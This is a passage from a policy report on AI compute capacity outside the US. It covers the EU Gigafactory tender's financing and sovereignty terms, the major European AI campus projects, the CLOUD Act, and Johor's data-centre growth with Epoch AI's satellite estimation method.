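The €20 billion of private money also seems to be derived from the rules rather than promised by investors. The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments can add another 17%. If €10 billion of public money covers 34% of the cost, the equipment costs about €29 billion, leaving about €19 billion for private investors to pay.

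Bidders may be consortia or companies set up for the purpose. Under the June terms, the coordinator of a bid must be based in the EU and controlled by EU owners. The bidders need a combined average turnover of more than €200 million a year, and they must have built and run an AI site of at least 5 megawatts. That size requirement is modest, since a full-sized Lot 2 site would need about 80 megawatts of IT power even if its chips were as efficient as those at Abilene.

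Outside experts then score each bid's technical quality, finances and likely effect on European AI. The final ranking also depends on how many chips the bidder offers and what it would charge public users per GPU-hour. National governments take no part in the scoring. Winners get up to 18 months from signing a contract to start the first phase, and up to 12 months to install the expansion for the second.

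### Buying computing time before it exists

*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, explains that the tender offers only to buy computing time, although the regulation allowed upfront payments. The private partners therefore have to raise the money and build the site first. Once EuroHPC JU has accepted the finished site, the operator can bill every quarter for the computing time it has delivered. The governments can pass this time on to researchers and companies, or resell it.

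The arrangement helps the operator borrow long before the first payment, because banks lend more readily to a project with a guaranteed customer. Commercial data centre developers often rely on long leases with Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the same reason. The public also takes less risk than it would with a grant, since it pays nothing if the site never opens.

Payments spread over five years are worth less than the same sum upfront. If investors want a return of 8%, €1 billion in five equal yearly payments is worth about €800 million at the start. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU said it would account for this difference when converting a contribution to construction costs into purchases, but the ceilings of €1 billion and €2 billion still limit what it can pay.

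Public purchases also cover less than 34% of a project's total cost, because the 34% share doesn't apply to the building or the site's general utilities. If servers make up about 80% of the upfront cost, as in the Carnegie Endowment's model, the purchases would equal about 27% of a gigafactory's upfront cost, and the operator would still have to pay for electricity and staff.

Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, thinks this is too little. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* ("Sold out"), he told a press conference in November 2026 that public customers were originally going to fill 30–35% of a site, but that this applies only to the computing part, so an operator could expect at most 10–15%. He said an operator would also have to keep 60% of its capacity available for the public sector, and Telekom's investors couldn't finance the resulting idle time.

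Höttges has an obvious interest in better terms. His 10–15% is well below the 27% above, though running costs would explain some of the difference. Telekom announced at the same event that its own AI site in Munich was sold out, so European customers exist. But the Munich site will have only 20 megawatts after an expansion, and a gigafactory would need customers for several times that capacity. Höttges's colleague Ferri Abolhassan said that money, land and even electricity were available, and that the real work was finding customers. If he is right, guaranteed public demand is the correct kind of help, and the argument is about how much governments should offer.

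### New deadlines and the likely bidders

The tender was originally due to close on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment.

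EuroHPC JU changed the timetable again on 5 November, this time only for Lot 1, which covers medium-sized sites. Bids for these sites are now due by 4 February 2027, while the deadline for large sites remains 3 December. EuroHPC JU explains in *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that some governments needed more time to finish their budgets and commit money, a problem the associations had warned about in March. For technical reasons, it also discarded every draft and submitted tender already in its system, so bidders for both lots had to file again. If governments must still confirm their funding six weeks before the deadline, those backing Lot 1 sites have until about 24 December.

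Several groups have announced that they want to bid, though this does not mean they have filed a tender. The most international is AI Gigafactory Northern (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Its members are the network company Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the energy-storage company Skeleton, and two neoclouds, Nscale and Verda. They would link four sites, in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia), Valmiera (Latvia) and Sweden. The June terms allow linked sites, but at least one would have to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

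Spain's bid is closer to a state project. Its members are the public technology company SETT, the Catalan government, Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). In September, that article described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026) reported that the three large private investors would together own 47% of the company behind the site. In mid-November the authorities approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site in Móra la Nova, a town in Catalonia. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026) gave the bid's deadline as 3 December, so the Spanish group was presumably aiming for Lot 2.

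Germany has more potential bidders, but their plans are less certain. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, were both potential bidders in July, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). Telekom has not decided whether to invest. The cloud company Polarise (2026) announced in August that it would bid as part of a consortium. The builder Hochtief, which ACS controls, was assembling another consortium, but the telecoms company Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos have left it, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026). EuroHPC JU expects the seven sites to be in at least seven countries, so these groups are probably competing for one German site.

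### What one gigafactory could buy

The Commission estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Nobody has published what the chips would cost a European consortium, but Epoch AI's standard rate for American sites, $37.9 million per megawatt of IT power, gives a rough answer. Abilene has about 1,237 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If a euro is worth $1.15, a €5 billion site would get

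$5,750 million ÷ $37.9 million ≈ 152 megawatts,

152 × 1,237 ≈ 188,000 H100-equivalents.

This is about 80,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A €4 billion site would get about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Both figures are well above the tender's minimum, so the minimum looks affordable. These estimates may be a little high, because a consortium that buys chips once or twice has less bargaining power than Oracle or Microsoft. But the sites will buy most of their chips in the second phase, around 2029, when a euro should buy more computing.

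A site with 188,000 H100-equivalents would have eight times JUPITER's capacity, which would help European researchers and start-ups substantially. But it would have only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2 and less than a fifth of Abilene's, and both of those sites are already running. The whole programme would cost €30 billion (about $35 billion), less than the estimated $47 billion for Colossus 2 alone. If the seven sites only met their minimum sizes, they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total, fewer than any one of the five largest American sites.

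The gap will probably be wider by the time the gigafactories open. Their first phases are unlikely to start before the second half of 2028, with a combined minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents. The world's stock was 15 million in January 2026. Even if it only doubled each year, much more slowly than it has been growing, it would reach about 85 million by mid-2028, and the minimum for the seven sites would add about a quarter of one per cent. The gigafactories will therefore do little to change how the world's AI compute is distributed, but they could still affect who in Europe gets to use large amounts of it, and on whose terms.

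### Who may take part

Those terms are in dispute. In March 2026 the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs through national associations, wrote to EuroHPC JU and the Commission. In the letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the Forum asks them to reject any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant or controlling position. It also asks for priority access to the capacity for European companies and researchers, and strict limits on access for everyone else. Otherwise, the Forum argues, Europe would spend billions strengthening the dependence it wants to escape.

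The Forum also had a legal argument. Regulation 2026/150 allows the EU to restrict or exclude companies from outside the participating countries if their involvement would harm its interests, autonomy or security. But under the same article, these restrictions shouldn't normally apply to companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement on gigafactories. The EU could therefore exclude American companies but didn't have to.

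The tender gives the Forum part of what it wanted. An American company can be a member or a subcontractor, because the June terms admit companies from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. The rule on EU control still prevents it from being the coordinator.

According to Open Future, the tender specifications also let hyperscalers be large anchor customers of a gigafactory and run their own services on the capacity they rent, and these services may be exempt from the site's general sovereignty conditions. In that case, the operator has to show how it would win more European customers over time. Public money could therefore help build a site that rents most of its chips to Microsoft or Amazon in its first years, which is close to what the Forum feared.

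This concession makes financial sense. If Höttges is right that public purchases fill too little of a site, other customers have to fill the rest, and few European companies need tens of thousands of GPUs. Open Future accepts this but questions the underlying assumption that European AI will come to need computing on this scale. Telekom's sold-out site is some evidence of growing demand, though only for a much smaller amount of computing. A stricter rule on customers would make the sites more European, but it would probably also mean fewer of them unless governments bought more of the computing time.

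### What a site with American chips gains

The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the consortia. The letters follow from the trade deal between the EU and the United States. In the two sides' joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, which is more than the whole gigafactory programme would cost.

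The Commission has little choice if it wants sites of this size soon, because no European company sells a comparable AI chip. The June slides encourage bidders to consider European hardware, particularly in phase two, but only where it is competitive. A letter of intent doesn't usually oblige anyone to deliver, and Nvidia couldn't ship chips to Europe if the US banned their export.

Two of the June conditions are hard to reconcile. One requires a gigafactory's infrastructure to be immune from interference under foreign law. Another requires operators who use American chips to guarantee that they will comply with any US restrictions on the chips' use. A European company that owned the building, employed the staff and held the data would still have to apply American rules about who may use the machines if they ran on American chips.

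How much independence this leaves Europe depends on the risk in question. A European operator offers real protection against an American cloud company cutting off a European customer or handing over data on the orders of an American court. The June terms require operators to keep all data in the EU and put the site's core operations under EU or national law. The protection is weaker for people who use a hyperscaler's service inside a gigafactory, since the hyperscaler remains subject to American law.

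If the United States stopped selling chips, a gigafactory would mainly give Europe a few more years of computing power, which would help in a dispute but wouldn't make Europe independent. Chips already installed would keep working, perhaps for five years or so, although repairs and software updates could become a problem. The site couldn't grow. Under the minimum sizes, a Lot 1 site installs two-thirds of its capacity in phase two and a Lot 2 site installs 60%, so most of the chips would still be on order if a ban came in 2028.

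The same conditions would make gigafactories some of the easiest sites outside the United States to include in a limit on compute. There would be at most seven projects. Operators couldn't move chips elsewhere without EuroHPC JU's agreement, and could admit users only from like-minded countries unless EuroHPC JU approved an exception. Representatives of the Commission and the paying governments would sit on a body that oversees each project. For US export controls, this is nearly as good as having the chips in the United States. A safety cap would be harder to agree on, because the governments that had to enforce it would be giving up computing time they had promised to buy.

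## National and private AI campuses in Europe

Companies in Europe began planning and building large AI sites well before the EU's gigafactory tender. These private projects usually get some help from the host government, and they don't have to follow the tender's rules on ownership and customers. The main projects in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Norway differ widely in how much has been built and who will use it.

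### France: a €50 billion plan and a smaller site with chips on order

Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau, is the planned home of a €50 billion ($58 billion) AI campus. Its funders are the Emirati investment fund MGX, France's state investment bank, the French AI developer Mistral and Nvidia, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report. In May 2025 the partners said the campus would eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts and that they hoped to open it in 2028. The price is consistent with that size, since $58 billion would pay for about 1,530 megawatts of data centre, including chips, at Epoch AI's rate of $37.9 million per megawatt. If the 1.4 gigawatts refers to IT power, the campus would be larger than Colossus 2 is now.

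In June 2026 the planners were still holding meetings for residents, and the regional environment authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary". Besides the state bank's money, the government mainly contributes electricity. President Emmanuel Macron promoted France's reliable nuclear power and available land when he presented the plan in February 2025.

Mistral is also building its own data centre in France. In March 2026 it finalised an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). If these GPUs perform like Nvidia's B200, they equal about 32,000 H100s, a third more than JUPITER.

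In July Microsoft agreed to use part of the GPU infrastructure that Mistral is developing in Europe, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). That same month, Mistral was arguing that France should reserve its cheap nuclear power for European firms and not sell it to American technology giants (Stan, *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the aim is for European firms to own the data centres, but less so if the aim is for them to use the electricity.

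### Germany: a small site that is already full

Deutsche Telekom's site in Munich is much smaller, but businesses are already using its Nvidia chips, which Telekom rents out as the Industrial AI Cloud. The first stage is sold out, and Telekom is investing almost €250 million more, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026). The expansion will double the number of GPUs to 20,000, according to *Deutsche Telekom verdoppelt Kapazitäten in Münchner KI-Fabrik auf 20.000 Nvidia-GPUs* (2026).

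Reports differ on whether Telekom is expanding its Munich site to 20 megawatts (Seyfferth 2026, *Telekom baut ihre Münchner KI-Fabrik aus*) or by 20 megawatts (Schilling, *NVIDIA B300*). An expansion by 20 megawatts fits the hardware better. The rated power of 20,000 B200s is 20 megawatts without the rest of the servers, and at Abilene's efficiency they would need about 37 megawatts of IT power. Unless many of the chips are smaller models, the finished site will probably be nearer 40 megawatts than the 20 given earlier, with up to 46,000 H100-equivalents.

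Telekom's expansion looks cheap at about €25,000 per added GPU, compared with the €52,000 or so per GPU that Mistral borrowed. Telekom may already have had much of the building and electrical equipment, or a partner may be paying for some of the hardware.

Public support for the Munich site is mostly indirect. The German state is Telekom's largest shareholder. The government has also signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on "physical AI" (AI for robots and other machines), according to Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*.

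### The United Kingdom: two stalled projects and one under construction

The British government has set up AI Growth Zones, where it offers data-centre developers financial incentives and priority access to power. The best-known project in a zone was Stargate UK, in north-east England. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said the company would explore taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. It blamed energy costs and regulation, but it was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

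Few of the plans for Stargate UK had been firm. Computer Weekly reported that Cobalt Park, the only site its backers named, has about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The law firm CMS cites a *Guardian* investigation that found £20 billion of a "potential" £30 billion investment was "totally hypothetical".

A lack of electricity stalled the other project, in Loughton, Essex. The neocloud Nscale planned to open what it billed as the country's largest AI supercomputer there in 2027. The site needs 90 megawatts, and the local network operator has told Nscale it can't supply that before the early 2030s, according to InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), relaying TechRadar. Microsoft, which would have been the main tenant, has since pulled out (DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*).

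A larger project is going ahead in North Lanarkshire, near Glasgow, where the Scottish company DataVita builds the data centres and the American neocloud CoreWeave rents them. When the government made the area a Growth Zone in January 2026, DataVita planned 500 megawatts of data centres and 1 gigawatt of wind and solar power connected directly to the site. It put the private investment at £8.2 billion ($11.3 billion), according to the finance news site BeBeez (2026). That would not cover the chips needed to fill 500 megawatts, which would cost about $19 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

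The funded part is much smaller. In August DataVita secured about £300 million in loans to expand its existing data centre, DV1, and build a second. CoreWeave has contracted for the full capacity of both for 15 years, according to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026). DV1 can support up to 40 megawatts, and CoreWeave plans to install Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra chips at one of DataVita's sites, BeBeez reported. If CoreWeave filled 40 megawatts with chips as efficient as Abilene's, it would have about 49,000 H100-equivalents.

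The state's contribution is mainly a promise to cover losses. The National Wealth Fund, a government-owned investor, guarantees £202 million, which is exactly 80% of the £252.5 million that ING, ABN AMRO and Santander are lending. The Scottish National Investment Bank adds £35 million of its own. The site could also get up to £24 off each megawatt-hour of grid electricity from April 2027, according to CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*. For a site that drew 40 megawatts all year, the discount would be worth

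40 MW × 8,760 hours × £24 ≈ £8.4 million a year.

At 500 megawatts it would be worth £105 million a year, so the discount could become the larger subsidy.

The other 460 megawatts are unlikely to follow soon. The government had promised that on-site renewables would power the whole complex by 2030, but *The Guardian* found that the developers had misrepresented those plans (Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?*). Britain's largest onshore wind farm produces only about two-thirds of the gigawatt the project would need (Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'*). DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said in August that work on site was well advanced and that customers had contracted for every megawatt (Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). He may be right about the two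 data centres with loans, but that doesn't answer the criticism of the larger plan.

### Norway: Microsoft takes OpenAI's place

Nscale is also building at Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, where power comes from hydroelectric dams. In July 2025 Nscale, OpenAI and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced the project as Stargate Norway. They planned to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026 and to start with 230 megawatts of capacity, rising later to 520, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI was to take about half of the initial capacity.

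OpenAI never signed a contract with Nscale. In April 2026 Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, agreed to rent 30,000 more chips there, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported. The chips are Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, one generation newer than Abilene's, and Nscale (2026) says it will deliver them in 2027. OpenAI can still use the site, but it will rent from Microsoft because that costs less, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. An American AI developer will therefore rent computing power in Norway from an American cloud company, which rents it from a British neocloud.

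Construction is under way but behind the original schedule. The builder Hent has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and should finish in 2027 (Fenstad 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). At Abilene's efficiency, 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 124,000 H100-equivalents, and Rubin chips should raise that number.

Norway mostly contributes grid capacity and local consent. Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025) describes how Narvik's councillors gave their consent. They were summoned to an extraordinary meeting and told beforehand only that it concerned an "industrial investment". They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back all the papers afterwards. The regional energy group Nordkraft has since formed a joint venture with Nscale to manage the data centre facilities in Narvik (Telecompaper's *Nscale sets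 up Narvik data centre management JV*).

Narvik depends heavily on Microsoft. In November 2026, Microsoft gave up an option to more than double a contract at an Nscale site in Texas, a month after leaving Loughton. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the option was worth tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft remains at Narvik, but Nscale would struggle to replace a tenant of that size quickly.

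### Announcements, building work and the wait for electricity

| Project | Announced | Latest known progress | Running in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju | €50 billion (February 2025); 1.4 GW (May 2025) | Meetings with residents (June 2026) | Nothing |
| Munich | Doubling to 20,000 GPUs (November 2026) | Second stage funded (November 2026) | First stage, about 10,000 GPUs |
| North Lanarkshire | 500 MW (January 2026) | Loans for two data centres, work on site (August 2026) | DV1, up to 40 MW; number of AI chips unclear |
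| Narvik | 230 MW, 100,000 GPUs by end of 2026 (July 2025) | Contracts for 100 MW of buildings, due in 2027 (September 2026) | Nothing |

OpenAI's change of plans set back Narvik and north-east England, but grid connection is the more general problem. In June 2025, electricity users of all kinds in Great Britain had been offered 125 gigawatts of capacity that was not yet connected, up from 41 gigawatts in November 2024. About 73 of the 125 gigawatts was for some 315 data-centre projects, while data centres that are already connected account for about 2 gigawatts. The whole country uses about 45 gigawatts at its winter peak. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) takes the connection figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, and the grid operator.

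Developers are unlikely to build all 73 gigawatts. A queue that triples in seven months probably contains many speculative applications, including several for the same data centre. Network operators can't easily tell which applications are serious. While they reserve capacity for all of them, a project with a tenant and funding may have to wait behind others that will never be built. Ofgem has proposed a fee for data centres that want a connection, which should drive out some speculators.

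The network needs new substations, transformers and power lines as well as a shorter queue. Shortages of grid equipment are one reason to doubt Lanarkshire's 2030 target, according to Data Centre Magazine's *What is CoreWeave and DataVita's AI Data Centre Challenge?*. About 100 British data centres plan to build their own gas power stations instead, as many American developers do.

Another solution is to build where the grid has power to spare. The lines between Scotland and England can't always carry all of Scotland's wind power south. A data centre north of that bottleneck can use electricity that the grid operator would otherwise pay wind farms not to produce, which is why Lanarkshire qualifies for a larger discount than sites elsewhere in Britain. Narvik is attractive for a similar reason, but northern Norway's grid is also running out of spare capacity. According to Valle (2026), in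 *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, Nscale wants up to a gigawatt for another site, in Hemnes, but the queue is already overfull and Nscale would get the power only if other applicants dropped out.

Telekom partly avoided Germany's slow timetable for grid connections by keeping its project small, since a grid operator can find 20 megawatts in a city much more easily than several hundred. France has a large electricity surplus, but a campus like Fouju still needs a connection big enough for a city, and it is not yet clear whether it can get one on time.

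### What the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) lets US investigators demand data from American companies that run services in Europe. Congress passed it in March 2018 because of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force outside the United States. The act requires cloud and communications providers subject to US jurisdiction to preserve or hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

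Investigators still need the same legal authority as for data in the United States. To obtain the contents of messages and files, they generally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause to believe that the contents include evidence of a crime. A subpoena or a lesser court order can be enough for subscriber details and some other records. The court can also forbid the provider from telling its customer about the request.

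The provider can ask the court to cancel or change the order if the customer is neither American nor living in the US and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the US. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022. Where there is no agreement, the provider can only ask the court to weigh the conflict under general legal principles. European data-protection law, which Norway also applies, restricts transfers of personal data on a foreign court's orders, so a provider may have to break one country's law to obey another's. Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's approval, though he said this had never happened.

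A US warrant can therefore cover the data of Microsoft's customers at Narvik, although the building is in Norway and Nscale is British. CoreWeave is also American, but it is less clear that a company renting out whole servers controls the data on them, especially if the customers keep the encryption keys. Telekom's customers in Munich are better protected, but may not be fully protected. Telekom does a lot of business in the United States through T-Mobile US, and prosecutors could argue that this puts the German parent under US jurisdiction.

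The CLOUD Act covers data and gives no authority over the computers themselves. US officials can't use it to run their own work on a European site, shut the site down or choose its customers. For that they would need other powers, such as sanctions or export controls.

### European capacity or American capacity in Europe

The tenant has the most say over how a site is used from day to day. At Narvik, Microsoft decides what runs on the chips it rents and which customers can use them. Nscale has to keep the chips working, and Norway can tax the site, inspect it or change the law that governs it. In Lanarkshire, DataVita is essentially a landlord, and CoreWeave will choose the customers for 15 years. The British guarantee gives the government influence over the project's finances, particularly if DataVita can't repay its loans, but it doesn't entitle British researchers to any time on the GPUs.

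Telekom has much more control over the Munich site because it operates the service and sells to customers directly. But it depends on Nvidia for both the chips and the DSX OS software that runs the service, according to vCluster Labs' *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026). Switching to another chip company would therefore mean replacing software as well as machines.

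It is not yet settled who will control the Fouju campus. MGX and Nvidia are foreign investors, while the French state has a stake in the site and legal authority over it. Mistral is the only funder that is an obvious European user, but its 13,800 GPUs need about 26 megawatts, so it couldn't fill the campus's 1.4 gigawatts soon. The campus would need other large tenants, and most companies that rent hundreds of megawatts are American.

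A rough count of the projects with firm funding or contracts supports the view that Europe is mainly hosting American capacity. Narvik's three buildings have 100 megawatts, DV1 up to 40 and Munich perhaps 40, and Mistral's GPUs add 26. American companies are the tenants for about 140 of these 206 megawatts, or two-thirds, excluding whatever Microsoft rents from Mistral. The total is only a quarter of Abilene's IT power. So far the Gulf's only role is providing money for the Fouju campus, which doesn't exist yet.

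American tenants arguably help Europe build its own capacity by making projects easier to finance, as the guaranteed public purchases in the gigafactory tender do. Microsoft's contract may let Mistral build more than it could otherwise afford, and Mistral will still own the site when the contract ends. American clouds also serve European customers, and Microsoft says the Narvik expansion is meant to meet growing demand across Europe.

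This argument works best where a European company owns the chips and electricity is plentiful. It is weaker where the grid queue is full, because a connection that serves an American tenant for 15 years isn't available to a European one during that time. The chips may also be obsolete when the contract ends, leaving the owner with a building and a grid connection but needing to buy new chips from Nvidia. These problems make Mistral's demand to reserve French power for European firms more reasonable, even if Mistral would benefit from it.

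These campuses complicate efforts to restrict compute less than their number suggests, because the US government could influence most of the firm capacity through Microsoft and CoreWeave, as well as through Nvidia. A safety cap would still need host governments to cooperate with inspections, and an EU agreement wouldn't cover the sites in Lanarkshire and Narvik, since Britain and Norway are outside the EU.

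## Johor and the data-centre boom in Southeast Asia

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centres in 2020. One campus there, DayOne's Nusajaya, now has an estimated 473 megawatts of IT power, more than twice the 206 megawatts of AI capacity that European projects have firmly funded or contracted. American companies rent most of that European capacity, while Johor's biggest tenant is probably Chinese.

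### Why building moved from Singapore

Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital hub because so many undersea cables land there, but it has little land and imports both water and power. By 2019 data centres were using 7% of its electricity, and the government stopped approving new ones, as Chandler recounts in *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (2025). It lifted the moratorium in January 2022 but still rations new capacity through competitive rounds. DayOne won a share in a pilot round, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's announcement *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center*. DayOne's Singapore site, now under construction, will have only about 20 megawatts of capacity.

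The *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) by AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, lists Malaysia's attractions for data centres. Its average electricity price was the lowest among Southeast Asia's five main economies, although a change in July 2025 may have raised data centres' bills by 10–14%. Its reserve of generating capacity was projected to be 28–36% until 2030. Johor is also close enough to Singapore for data centres to connect to Singapore's cables cheaply and with little delay, and to call in Singaporean engineers when something breaks.

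Getting a grid connection quickly may have mattered more than cheap electricity. In 2023 Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, started a scheme to connect data centres within 12 months, down from more than three years. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of an American site, a year's delay costs the developer more than a doubling of the electricity price would. If that also holds in Malaysia, the faster connection was worth more than any plausible discount on power.

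The government also offers tax breaks. A new digital infrastructure company can choose between a tax allowance equal to 60% or 100% of its capital spending and a reduced income tax rate of 10% or 15%. The percentage depends on conditions such as how many local people the company employs full-time.

At first Johor mostly took projects that Singapore had turned away. The AI boom then brought demand for training models, which involves long computations that don't need quick exchanges with users. A developer can therefore train in Johor even if its engineers and customers are thousands of kilometres away, so Johor now competes with sites all over the world. AMRO's economists also think the technology dispute between the United States and China has helped Malaysia, because it is a neutral country where companies from both sides can invest.

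### Capacity in use and capacity on paper

Figures for Johor's capacity differ widely depending on what they include. For 2024, Chandler cites an estimate of over 1,500 megawatts from the data company DC Byte, while AMRO uses the property consultancy Knight Frank's count of 397 megawatts in operation. DC Byte's figure probably includes sites still under construction.

The most useful recent figures come from the property companies Knight Frank and JLL. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026) reports JLL's estimates, and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports Knight Frank's.

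| Measure | Megawatts | Area | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation at the end of 2025 | 1,025 | Malaysia | JLL |
| Forecast to be in operation at the end of 2026 | about 2,100 | Malaysia | JLL |
| Under construction | 1,500 | Johor | JLL |
| Under construction | 600 | Greater Kuala Lumpur | JLL |
| Planned in addition | 4,000 | Malaysia | JLL |
| Live IT capacity in 2026 | 1,110 | Johor | Knight Frank |
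| Pipeline of future capacity | 8,542 | Johor | Knight Frank |

JLL's forecast looks achievable, since it requires only about half the capacity under construction to open in 2026. The pipeline is much less certain. Knight Frank's figure for Johor alone is 40% higher than everything JLL counts as planned or under construction in all of Malaysia, so it must include projects at a very early stage. In December 2024, 38 Malaysian projects had agreements with the utility for up to 5.9 gigawatts of electricity but were using 405 megawatts. Some of that gap is normal, because a data centre takes years to build and fill.

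Knight Frank also found that only 0.7% of Johor's colocation capacity was vacant, compared with 4.9% in Singapore. If that rate applied to all 1,110 megawatts, about 8 megawatts would be free. The low vacancy rate is good evidence that customers want the existing space, but it doesn't show that they will want eight times as much. Operators such as DayOne usually build for a customer who has already signed a contract, so new halls are seldom empty even when the wider market is weak.

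None of these figures can be converted into H100-equivalents, because they combine AI chips with ordinary servers. That requires looking at individual sites.

### How Epoch AI reconstructs DayOne Nusajaya

DayOne began as the international business of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, and became independent in 2025. GDS still owned about 19.4% of DayOne after DayOne's latest funding round, slightly less than each of the two largest shareholders, the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse. These figures come from DayOne's filing for a US stock-market listing, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised in *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* ("ByteDance's compute supplier is going public", 2026).

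Workers began clearing land for the AI part of the Nusajaya campus in June 2023. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* covers the site's development since then but excludes three older buildings as unsuitable for large-scale AI.

| Date | Buildings counted as running | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1–2 | 50 | 34,000 | DayOne's own figures |
| January 2026 | 1–6 | 240 | 282,000 | Buildings look complete |
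| October 2026 | 1–10 | 473 | 584,000 | Projection from the buildings' state in April |

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI looks at its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the capacity of each unit:

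IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* tests its way of estimating cooling capacity on a Google building in Nebraska. The building's seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

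The computing capacity that this power can support depends on the type of chip. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what was on sale when each building opened and what the owner is thought to have bought. For Nusajaya, it assumes Nvidia H100s and, in the newer buildings, B300s. On those assumptions, the first two buildings have 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the other eight have about 1,300. If the whole campus used H100s, it would have only about 320,000 H100-equivalents.

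The $17.9 billion estimate for Nusajaya uses the same standard rate per megawatt as Epoch AI's American figures, so it is not adjusted for Malaysian wages. Of the $38 million per megawatt, about $26 million is for servers and networks and $12 million is for the building, land and utilities. For Nusajaya, that means roughly $12.3 billion for computing equipment and $5.7 billion for the rest.

### How far to trust the estimate

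Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Nusajaya, that range is about 340 to 660 megawatts, or 420,000 to 820,000 H100-equivalents if the assumed mix of chips is right. The cooling model alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction, although its errors have been much smaller where Epoch AI could check. Those checks make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the analysts adjusted it to fit some of the same data.

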